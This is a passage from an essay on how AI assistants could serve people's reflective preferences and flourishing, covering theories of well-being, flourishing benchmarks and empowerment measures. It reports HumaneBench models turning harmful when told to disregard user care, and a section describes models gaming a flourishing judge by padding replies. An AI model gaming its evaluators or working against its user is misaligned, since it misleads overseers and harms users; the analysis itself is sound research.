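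Railton sees the problem and is hopeful about it. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, he says, then several things are equally good for A, which is no paradox. He also observes that as people's beliefs become more alike, their wants tend to as well, so complete information may fix a person's desires fairly precisely. This works only if the order in which she learns things doesn't matter in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". For example, a student who starts with either a great reporter's memoirs or the figures on newspaper closures may never take an interest in the other.

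A developer can still use idealisation where the different corrections agree. Nearly every plausible version of the student would want to know that her draft is weak, including those who would then ask for the essay. But they would disagree about whether the assistant should write it. Carlsmith concludes that a person can't always wait to discover what an ideal self would say and must partly decide who to be. If he is right, there may be no answer about the essay for an assistant to find until the student has made up her mind.

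### The rational agent inside

When experiments showed that people's choices depend on irrelevant details, many economists adopted their own form of idealisation, trying to work out what people would have chosen without reasoning errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this preference purification. It argues that the approach rests on an implausible picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, which the economist has to get past to find out what the agent really wants.

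One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is prominently displayed. If he had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control, he would know exactly what cake and fruit are like, but he might still find whichever is displayed prominently more tempting. His switching wouldn't be due to a mistake in reasoning, so removing mistakes doesn't reveal whether he "really" prefers fruit.

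At midnight a student wants her essay finished, and on Sunday afternoon she wants to write well. Perhaps her Sunday wish is no more real than her midnight one, and she just wants different things at different times. That possibility is a serious difficulty for an assistant that claims to know what she really wants.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can use coherence as a standard for judging the customer's preferences, and ask what they would look like if they met it, without supposing that a coherent agent already exists inside the customer.

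Beck's distinction answers the psychological complaint, but coherence alone often doesn't determine what a person would prefer. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She could become coherent by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first would put San Francisco at the top of her ranking, reversing the second would put Los Angeles there, and reversing the third would put New York there. A travel assistant that purified her preferences could therefore send her to any of the three cities and claim to have removed an inconsistency. It would do better to point out the circle and ask her to choose.

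### What an assistant could actually do

No assistant can give the student complete knowledge or run a parliament of her possible selves. It can use data to infer what she would want, ask her, help her think, or combine these methods.

Yudkowsky's comments on the *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* post describe how an AI could, in principle, infer what a wiser version of a person would want. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions and separates her values from her beliefs. It then replaces her beliefs with its own, better ones and runs the model again. If a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, the corrected model predicts that he would reach for water instead.

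In the student's case, a false belief is harder to tell from an unusual value. Suppose she values a free evening at 4 and becoming a much better writer at 20. She thinks an evening of revision has a 10% chance of making her one, so revising is worth 2 to her and she asks for the essay. If the true chance is 30%, revising is worth 6, and she would choose it if she knew. But suppose she does know the chance is 30% and values better writing at only 10. Revising is then worth 3, and she asks for the essay without having made any mistake. Her request is the same in both cases, so an assistant that corrects her belief is assuming that she has ordinary ambitions and is misinformed about the chance.

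More data could help, particularly on what similar students later came to think, but someone must still decide how sure the assistant should be before acting. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the student would, on reflection, want coaching. If coaching her by mistake is as bad as writing the essay by mistake, it should coach. If coaching her by mistake is three times as bad, because it leaves her without an essay tonight, it should write the essay, since 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7. The developer chooses that factor of three, because it isn't in the students' data.

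An assistant could separate the two cases by asking her how much she thinks an evening's revision would help and how much she cares about writing well. This leaves the judgement with her, though the wording can influence it. She might choose to revise if asked "Do you want to become a better writer?" but not if asked "Would you like your evening back?" Railton notes that asking people about their preferences, or even getting them to reflect, tends to change the preferences they express. People can also have preferences that they struggle to put into words, as the participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment seem to have found.

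An assistant can sometimes avoid this problem by offering a sample. Sobel observes that a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what will please the child, even though the child doesn't want it yet. The student could try ten minutes of coaching on her opening paragraph and then say whether she wants more or would rather have the essay. This gives her some of the experience that an ideal adviser would have. But a sample favours coaching that is enjoyable straight away, and the most useful kind may not be.

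Helping her reflect comes closest to Brandt's procedure. The assistant could tell her what practice does for writing, ask what she hopes to get from the course, and remind her how she felt about earlier essays. But it must choose which facts to mention, in what order, and when to stop. A company that wants her to study will probably have it stop once she has agreed to revise, while one that wants her to be pleased with the product may have it stop at the first sign of irritation. It would be fairer to give her the strongest case for each choice, let her ask for more on either, and hold the conversation on a day when nothing is due. Even these precautions reflect a view about what counts as good thinking. Whether the assistant may hold her to her conclusion when she returns at midnight depends on what she agreed to.

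She might do all this carefully and find that she still doesn't care about writing. If full information wouldn't change that, then on Railton's theory writing well for its own sake isn't part of her good. He accepts that some people may by nature flourish on things others find unappealing. A preference-centred designer would think this is the right result. A development-centred designer who still thinks she is missing something needs an account of a good life that doesn't depend on what she would want.

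## Defining and measuring flourishing

A designer needs a theory of well-being, an account of what makes a life go well, to judge what is good for the student who doesn't care about writing by something other than her wants. Building that theory into an assistant also requires a way to measure well-being. Companies and universities have begun to publish such measures, and the scores depend heavily on choices philosophers have debated for decades.

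### Four theories of a good life

Laukkonen and colleagues sort the main theories into four families.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | What an AI would pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (hedonic) | Feeling good, being satisfied with life and avoiding suffering | Whatever makes the user happiest over her whole life |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants, perhaps after correcting for ignorance | Her goals, whatever they are |
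| Objective list | Having certain things, such as friendship and understanding, whether or not one wants them | More of the things on the list |
| Perfectionism | Developing and using human capacities well | Her exercise of reason, courage and other abilities |

If the indifferent student would enjoy a free evening and never miss the practice, hedonist and desire theories both favour writing her essay for her. Perfectionism favours coaching her instead. An objective-list theory favours coaching only if the list includes something she would gain from it, such as understanding or achievement, and that gain outweighs the free evening.

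Pleasure matters, but it may not be enough. In Microsoft's *What should we want from machines?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu imagines a drug called fantasia that makes people healthier and happier but leads them to withdraw from work, politics and one another. He thinks most people would refuse it. Robert Nozick made a similar argument in 1974 about an imaginary machine that could supply any experience. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already living in such a machine, many chose to stay, so some of the resistance to entering one may just be attachment to the life people already have.

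Desire theories face a different problem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a man who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems but enjoys only counting blades of grass. On these theories, if he knows the facts and still wants nothing else, counting grass is good for him, and Rawls accepts this. An AI assistant built on a desire theory would help him keep counting. Anyone who thinks he is missing friendship or wasting his gift will prefer one of the other two theories.

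### Writing a list

John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion as basic goods. Guy Fletcher's 2013 defence of objective lists proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Only friendship clearly appears on both lists. An assistant built on Finnis's list would support a user's religious life for its own sake, while one built on Fletcher's would need another reason to do so.

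Philosophers usually defend an item on a list of what makes a life go well by comparing two lives that are identical except that one includes it. If the life with friends seems better, friendship goes on the list. People with different upbringings may judge these comparisons differently. Such disagreement wouldn't prove that no list is right, but it would give an AI company reason to doubt its own.

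A list also doesn't specify how to weigh one item against another. The student who can either spend the evening with a friend or improve her essay must choose between friendship and achievement. A list theorist can say that both choices are reasonable and that no exact exchange rate exists. That is a sensible answer for a person, but little help to a developer whose training method needs one score for each answer.

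The hardest objection to defining flourishing by a list of goods is that a person may feel nothing for something on it. Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), calls a view of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to engage them. Suppose a man loves counting blades of grass, and an assistant fills his week with concerts and dinner parties. If he goes along, feels nothing and wishes he were on a lawn, it is hard to believe that his life is improving.

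Fletcher replies that the goods on his list already involve caring. Nobody has a friend they are indifferent to, so the man still lacks friendship after the assistant arranges dinners, and he can get it only by coming to like someone. Derek Parfit suggested a related compromise in 1984, that a person's good consists in enjoying things worth enjoying. Either view gives an assistant a reason to offer the student a little good coaching, but little reason to persist if she stays bored.

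### Perfectionism

Perfectionists try to explain why certain goods matter by deriving them from human nature. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), which follows Aristotle, identifies these goods as bodily excellence and the excellent use of theoretical and practical reason. Of the four families, perfectionism fits development-centred AI most closely, because on this view a finished essay adds nothing to a student's excellence if she used none of her abilities to produce it.

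One difficulty for perfectionists is choosing which human capacities count towards flourishing. Humans are unusually good at lying and at organised cruelty, and a perfectionist who leaves these out seems to be using some standard other than human nature. Another difficulty is that greater excellence may not bring greater well-being. A gifted mathematician who hates mathematics might be content as a gardener. She would be more accomplished if she stayed in mathematics, but it is much less clear that she would be better off.

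Hurka largely avoids this objection because he offers perfectionism as an account of a good human life, not of well-being. A developer can't avoid it so easily, because an assistant that pushed the mathematician to continue would make her more admirable but couldn't honestly tell her that this was for her own benefit.

### Capabilities

Sen and Nussbaum's approach focuses on people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than what they achieve. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. An assistant built on this idea would make sure a student could learn to write well if she wanted to, but leave the choice to her.

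Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that extra play can't make up for a lack of bodily safety. Adults may choose not to use a capability, but she allows society to require things of children, such as going to school, so it matters a good deal whether a student is fifteen or thirty.

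In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen accepts that people need lists of capabilities for particular purposes but objects to theorists drawing up one final list without public discussion. He argues that what belongs on a list depends on its use, and that discussion can change people's view of what matters. Nussbaum replies that the capability approach needs a list to distinguish the freedoms justice requires from those that are trivial or harmful. She keeps the items on her list general so that different societies can specify them differently.

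A fixed list has a practical advantage for AI, because outsiders can test a system against it and object to what the list omits. Sen's approach better suits a product with users in two hundred countries, but only if those users have a say. If the company skips that discussion, its engineers will end up choosing the list themselves.

In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), Alex John London and Hoda Heidari apply the capability approach to AI. They argue that a system meaningfully benefits someone when it makes her better able to advance her life plan and well-being while upholding her basic rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Coaching would therefore benefit a student who hopes to be a journalist, but forcing it on a student who has no use for it would look like paternalism. The framework is least useful for people who have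 no settled life plan yet, including many students.

### Positive Alignment

In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed making flourishing a technical target for AI. They define positive alignment as developing systems that stay safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" means many institutions share authority over what the systems promote, and "user-authored" means people decide for themselves what flourishing is.

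They argue that safety work sets minimum standards but doesn't give AI a positive aim. A model can refuse to help with weapons and avoid every slur, and still tell the student that her weak draft is brilliant. In their account, safety training pushes a system away from known dangers but leaves a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would also steer the system towards good behaviour within that range. They suggest this might prevent faults such as flattery without developers having to list each one first.

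This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no experiment on a model to test it. The paper offers an analogy with psychology, where treatments aimed at building strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. It also acknowledges that people can agree more easily on harms than on what makes a good life. A defender of the existing approach could say that a company should set only a floor for strangers, who can choose their own direction above it.

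The training proposals cover most of a model's development:

- Developers would add more writing that shows good relationships and varied ethical traditions, as well as filtering out toxic text.
- Reward models would represent conflicts between values, such as honesty and comfort, instead of collapsing them into one number.
- Training data would include interactions over long periods, so that a model could help people revisit decisions and sometimes resist a passing wish that conflicts with their stated goals.
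- The assistant's memory would give long-term projects priority over impulsive requests.

The last two proposals require the system to decide what counts as an impulse. If the student says in September that she wants to write well, then in November asks for a finished essay, she may be giving in to one, or she may have changed her mind.

Laukkonen and colleagues raise similar doubts themselves. They ask when a system may resist what a user says she wants, and what should happen if its view of her flourishing contradicts her own. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, whom a developer must answer to if the system fails or disadvantages some groups, and how to measure success. They say these questions have no purely technical answers, and warn that any attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism.

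The positive alignment proposal also does not choose among the four theories. It treats them as parts of one process, in which virtues help people reach goals and reaching goals makes them happy. This works when the theories support the same response, but they support different ones for the indifferent student. Since the proposal leaves such decisions to users, she would get her essay if she wants it on reflection. Positive alignment is therefore closer to serving reflective preferences than its name suggests.

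### From a questionnaire to a benchmark

Developers who want to measure flourishing usually start from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists his six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, good character, relationships, and financial security. He treats the first five as ends in themselves and financial security as a means to sustain them. People rate their own lives, for instance by saying how content they are with their friendships or how worthwhile they find what they do.

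VanderWeele chose domains that nearly everyone wants as ends in themselves. This is a fairly good answer to the question of who decides what belongs on the list, but it makes the list depend on what people want, so it may not satisfy someone looking for a fully independent standard. Self-ratings can also be too high where people have learned to expect little.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turned these domains into a test for AI models called the Flourishing AI Benchmark and added a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it. The researchers partly justified the addition with findings that people active in a church tend to flourish more in other ways, but those findings fit his view at least as well. Gloo, the company that directed the work, describes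 itself in *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs Across Key Dimensions* as a technology platform for the "faith ecosystem."

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 70% have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. The rest are open questions, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models acting as experts judge the replies using 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is actionable. A judge for one dimension can also score replies to questions about another. For example, the relationships judge may score an answer about retirement savings if it suggests talking to one's family.

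Each dimension has three scores, one for correct answers, one for open questions and one for replies to questions from other dimensions. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 28 models, with an overall score of 72 out of 100. No model reached 90, a target that the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. On faith, o3 got 74 for factual questions, 43 for open ones and 25 for replies to questions from other dimensions. Including faith in the list of dimensions lowered o3's overall score from 78 to 72.

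Some of the scores are probably poor measures of flourishing. GPT-4o mini scored 85 on open questions about character but got only 6% right on multiple-choice questions about which of two actions is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards of 2020. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%. A result so far below chance suggests that the model had trouble with the format, but it still lowered the model's character score to 34.

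### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Hilliard and colleagues combine the dimensions with a geometric mean. For seven scores, the two kinds of average are

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇) / 7

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇)^(1/7)

The geometric mean falls further when one score is much lower than the rest. Two models in the 2025 results swap ranks depending on which average is used.

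| Dimension | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 66 | 44 |
| Relationships | 61 | 63 |
| Faith | 32 | 31 |
| Finances | 72 | 83 |
| Happiness | 60 | 67 |
| Meaning | 50 | 48 |
| Health | 59 | 69 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 57.1 | **57.9** |
| **Geometric mean** | **55.6** | 55.3 |

Mistral Small 3 has more points in total, but it falls behind under the geometric mean because it scored only 44 for character. The gap is only 0.3 points, and the researchers tested each model once, so the result is not a good basis for choosing between these models.

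The formula also determines how much a gain in each dimension counts toward the overall score. Under the arithmetic mean, an extra point in any dimension adds 1/7, or about 0.14. Under the geometric mean, it adds roughly the overall score divided by seven times the score in that dimension. For Mistral, an extra point in faith adds about 0.25 and an extra point in finances about 0.10. Nobody argued that faith matters 2.7 times as much as money; the ratio follows from the formula and the model's current scores.

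Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't hide weakness in another. The geometric mean only reduces this problem. With two dimensions, scores of 25 and 100 have a geometric mean of 50, the same as two scores of 50. Under Nussbaum's minimum levels, a high score in one dimension couldn't make up for a score below the minimum in another. Ruan and colleagues also want safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one domain.

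### Later results and other benchmarks

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, covers 36 models. GPT OSS 120B and the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have the highest scores, at 83 to 84. The top score in the original paper was 72, but the scale seems to have changed since then, so the rise is not good evidence of progress. The original paper gave its 28 models overall scores from 44 to 72, while Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) gives a range from the high 40s to the high 80s for the same group.

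The scores also change when they should stay stable. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice character questions fell from 83% to 37%. GPT OSS 120B, whose weights are public and so presumably hadn't changed, rose from 0 to the 70s and 80s on several faith questions. Gloo used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges both times and says it can't control changes in how they work.

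Gloo then scored the same models from a Christian perspective, and every model did worse. The average faith score fell from 80 to 50. GPT-5.2 lost 4 points overall and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 19. Gloo concludes that the models default to secular answers, but an assistant trying to be fair to people of every religion would also lose points under this rubric. In December, the only model that improved under the rubric was one fitted with Gloo's guardrails. Gloo sells AI to religious organisations, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

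Building Humane Technology, which Rumage (2025) describes as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), built HumaneBench to test whether a model keeps looking after users when told not to. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the test gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Each model answered with its normal settings, with instructions to follow humane principles, and with instructions to disregard them. ForkLog reports that 67% of the models began acting harmfully when told to disregard the principles. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept looking after users.

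The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of which were also among the four successful models. Human judges would make the result more convincing, though the overlap doesn't prove favouritism. A model that follows a company's instructions to work against its user serves neither her preferences nor her growth, so the finding matters to both sides of the debate.

HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, measures support for human agency, a narrower part of flourishing. It tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models write the simulated requests and grade the replies. The assistants tested showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall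 but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single average would have hidden. More capable models weren't consistently better.

### What single answers leave out

These three benchmarks mostly score one reply at a time. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a 2026 project, supported by Google.org, that tests whole conversations. It has 809 metrics, each naming a behaviour to encourage or avoid. For each metric, a language model plays three teenagers and three adults who put pressure on the assistant over several exchanges. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations, which another language model judged.

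Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they showed 45.9% of the desirable behaviours and avoided 16.3% of the undesirable ones. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. The model would have received credit for good teaching in a test that covered only its first reply.

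The figures describe behaviour under deliberate pressure, not how often it happens in ordinary use. The majority view of outside experts matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, but on some metrics the experts hardly agreed with one another. ImpactBench lets readers decide how much each area matters, much as Sen would want. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

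Even if each of an assistant's replies would earn a perfect score, the conversations may form a bad pattern over time. Suppose a woman describes an argument with her sister, and the assistant kindly and honestly suggests calling her. The advice is good and she follows it, and if she asks again the next night, the advice may still be good. But after a year of asking, she may be unable to have a difficult conversation without consulting the assistant first.

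To detect this, researchers would have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use the assistant. Laukkonen and colleagues call for such studies, and suggest tracking people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection in the meantime as early signs of how they will do later. The long-term studies are expensive. Suppose people's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and a year with the assistant changes the average by 0.1. A randomised trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. An effect that small could still matter a lot across a billion users.

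### Gaming a flourishing score

Training a model to raise a flourishing score carries the same risk as training it on approval ratings, because the model can learn what the judge rewards. If the judge favors replies that mention family and purpose, an assistant asked about retirement savings can add a paragraph on each. Under the geometric mean, the easiest way to raise the overall score is often to raise the lowest dimension, so a developer might raise it more by adding religious language to answers about money than by improving the financial advice.

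The scoring rules create other odd incentives. In the 2025 version of the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a reply that only refers the question to someone else gets the minimum score, the same as a harmful one. ImpactBench marks models down for offering medical diagnoses without a clinician's oversight. A model trained on the first benchmark could learn to give diagnoses that ImpactBench would penalize.

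Asking people how their lives are going avoids some of these problems, but a company can still raise the average rating without helping anyone. If seven users rate their lives at 8 and three rate them at 3, the average is 6.5. If the three unhappy users leave, the average rises to 8. A companion chatbot could also make a man more content with his friendships by persuading him to expect less of them, and this adaptive preference would look like a success.

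Ruan and colleagues say their framework isn't ready to use as a reward function because nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial. A developer who still trains on a flourishing score can notice gaming more easily by checking the results against a measure not used in training. If the judge's scores for relationships rise but users see their friends no more often than before, the model has probably learned to satisfy the judge.

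## Assistance that builds a person's abilities

A developer can try to make people more capable without scoring how well their lives are going. The student with the weak draft would learn to write, the nurse would learn astronomy, and each would decide how to use what they learned. This requires less agreement about the good life than scoring flourishing does. The developer still needs some idea of what helping people grow involves, a way to tell whether they can do more than before, and evidence about which kinds of help leave them able to manage alone.

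### Support for growth that the person directs

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) asked whether a machine could act lovingly without pretending to feel anything. Lehman drew on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who saw love as a learnable skill of supporting another person's growth. For Fromm, this skill combines active concern for the person's life and growth (care), readiness to respond to them (responsibility), wanting them to grow in their own way and not for the helper's benefit (respect), and an understanding of them that deepens over time (knowledge). Respect keeps care from becoming overbearing. Lehman wanted these principles to guide social media feeds as well as chatbots. He would rather a system help lonely people meet one another than give each of them an artificial companion.

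He built a simulation called Maslow's gridworld to show what goes wrong without such principles. The psychologist Abraham Maslow held that people seek to meet their needs in roughly this order: basic physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and finally self-actualisation, or realising their potential. In the simulation, a person moves around a grid of 64 squares, some of which meet one of these needs. Each need has a level from 0 to 100 that falls by 1 at every step. Standing on a square that meets a need raises that need's level by 7 times the square's "replenishment rate". The person attends to her most basic unmet need and heads for the most attractive square she remembers that meets it. She stays until that need is full or a more basic one drops to zero.

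In the supportive environment, more attractive squares meet needs better. In the adversarial environment, Lehman adds squares for belonging that are more attractive than the ordinary ones but work more slowly, much like a compulsive feed. On an ordinary square, with a rate of 1, belonging rises by 6 points a step after decay and fills up in about 17 steps. At a rate of 0.25, it rises by only 0.75 points a step and takes 133 steps. But the simulated person gets hungry after 100 steps even if she arrived well fed. She has to leave to eat before her need for belonging is met, then returns to the same attractive square, and seldom progresses to esteem.

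Simulated people in the adversarial environment met fewer needs on average. Lehman then let an evolutionary search redesign the grid to maximise engagement. At first, people's needs were better met as engagement rose. Later, the search produced grids with many attractive squares that barely satisfied anyone, and engagement stayed high while flourishing fell. A company tracking both measures early on would have concluded that engagement was a good target.

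The simulation shows only that these results follow from its rules. It can't show that real feeds resemble the slow squares or that human needs come in this order, and many people do creative work while they are lonely. Lehman doesn't claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true, only that it is a richer picture than one in which people always choose what is good for them. But the order affects the result, because a person who could pursue esteem while still lacking company would probably lose less to the slow squares.

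He also tested whether a language model could apply Fromm's principles. For the principle of care, he turned the simulated person's movements into sentences such as "The person browsed social media for 280 minutes" and asked OpenAI's davinci-003 whether she was growing and flourishing. It told the two environments apart in all 15 runs of each. The test was easy because the sentences described the good source of belonging as meeting friends and the bad one as social media, so a model that had only learned the common view of social media would have passed.

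Lehman's next experiment exposed that weakness. He created simulated users who thrived on long hours online, for instance because they had found a supportive community of artists, and the first system wrongly judged that they were not flourishing. A second system, designed to show respect, asked users how they experienced their time online and correctly distinguished those who were thriving from those who felt addicted. But a language model played the users, and it had been told how social media affected them. Real users may not know how it affects them, or may say they are fine because they want to be left alone.

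In the experiment on knowledge, Lehman had a model read invented diaries about relationships and infer whether each partner was anxious, avoidant or secure. It did well when one partner was anxious and the other avoidant, but it usually mistook insecure people for secure ones when their partners were secure. In a final simulation, users whose app told them about the pattern in their relationships learned to choose secure partners sooner than users without the app, who eventually learned this from experience. Lehman had programmed each correct message to raise a user's self-awareness by a fixed amount, so the result doesn't show that real people would act on such a message.

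In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Lehman described early work with readers' book reviews, aimed at recommending books that would contribute to a reader's development. When he ranked books by how often reviewers said the books had changed their lives, self-help came first, which may reflect the excitement of a new idea more than lasting benefit. He suggested that a recommender could instead describe how a book might affect the reader, or let her say that she would love to appreciate *Ulysses* one day and ask what she would need to do first. She would then choose the goal, as Callard's music student does, but the system would still choose the steps toward it.

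Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, argues that a carer should accept people as they are while enabling them to care for others and, eventually, to stop needing care. He discusses E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine meets people's daily needs so completely that they can't live without it or look after one another. Suppose the student uses a writing coach five nights a week in September and once a fortnight by June. By Christian's standard the coach may have succeeded, although the company's engagement figures would suggest it was losing a customer. But she may instead have given up on writing, so someone would have to look at what she can now write alone.

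Christian grants that care near the end of life can't aim at independence in the same way. He also points out that parents sometimes have to refuse what a child wants, which is in some tension with acceptance and raises the question of paternalism.

### Measuring what a person can do

Neither Fromm's principles nor Christian's standard gives a training algorithm a number to increase. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one, which they called empowerment. It measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next:

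empowerment = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is what the person does over some period, and S′ is the state of the world at the end. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, measured in bits. I is mutual information, how much uncertainty about the result disappears once we know what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If she can reliably bring about any of n different results, her empowerment is log₂ n.

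Suppose a woman in a hallway can reach four rooms. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot opens a door she couldn't open herself and four more rooms become reachable, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If she could already reach 64 rooms, the same door would add only 0.09 bits, so extra rooms add more when a person has few. But if she ended up in one of the eight rooms at random whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, because it measures how much her actions control where she ends up.

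A robot can give this kind of help without knowing where a person wants to go. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) presents it as a way to assist people whose goals a machine can't reliably guess. If heavy objects block a corridor, for example, a robot could carry the person past them or move them aside so that she can walk. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that clears the path.

They first tested the idea in a simulation where blocks trapped a person and an assistant could move them. When the assistant had to infer the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the person always reached it. When the person was trapped in the centre of the grid and the assistant considered every square a possible goal, the success rate fell to 50%. Sometimes the assistant pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside it, giving no further clue, and neither of them moved again.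 An assistant that increased the person's empowerment succeeded every time but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.6 for the assistant that had two candidates.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. An AI copilot adjusted the player's controls without knowing where the site was. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for a rough proxy for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Players rated their control higher with this copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because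 a craft in the air has more options than one that has landed.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called effective empowerment, which works in more complicated settings. It drops the maximum and calculates the mutual information from how the person actually behaves. If the woman visits her four rooms equally often, the result is still 2 bits. If she always goes to the kitchen, it is zero, because we learn nothing new from her actions. This version gives the robot no credit for opening doors she never uses. But it also treats someone with a settled routine as powerless, and an assistant could raise her score by making her less predictable.

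Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant scored 91 when the assistant tried to empower the cook, 69 when it acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's goals. The gains in two other kitchens were smaller. They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees that people do well on average across all the goals they might have, provided that these goals are spread evenly over every possible state, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead.

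A guarantee about the average may not hold for a particular person. Suppose the robot blocks the kitchen when it opens the door to the four new rooms. The woman can now reach seven rooms, so her empowerment in the original sense rises from 2 bits to 2.8, but she is worse off if all she wants is dinner.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to real programmers. Coding assistants often write a long passage that starts well and then builds the wrong thing. The researchers trained theirs to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was in programs that people had written. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 77%, but adding the fourth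 lowers it to 31%. With a 50% cut-off, the assistant would learn to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. The study was small, but it suggests that people can also want an assistant that leaves decisions to them. It didn't test whether the participants became better programmers.

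### What empowerment leaves out

Someone choosing between 16 typefaces has 4 bits of empowerment, while someone choosing whether to go to university has 1, because the formula gives every distinguishable result the same weight, however trivial. A designer could treat all the typefaces as one result, but would then be judging which differences matter and so what is worth having. The measure was attractive partly because it avoided that judgement.

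The formula can also count against good choices that close off others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. A system that simply maximised options might discourage people from having children, which the researchers don't want. Learning can also reduce a person's options in the short run. If the student spends her evening on coaching, she can do less that night but perhaps much more in a year. If a designer sets the measure to cover only the next few hours, the coaching will count as a loss.

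These methods usually calculate empowerment with the assistant present, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants people to grow. Suppose the woman could reach four rooms on her own before the robot arrived and can reach eight with its help. After a year of being carried, she is so weak that she can reach only two alone. Her unaided empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 1, but the aided figure is still 3 bits, so training on that figure doesn't reward the robot for letting her walk. Calculating her empowerment without the robot would correct this, but for someone who will never walk again, the aided figure is the one that matters.

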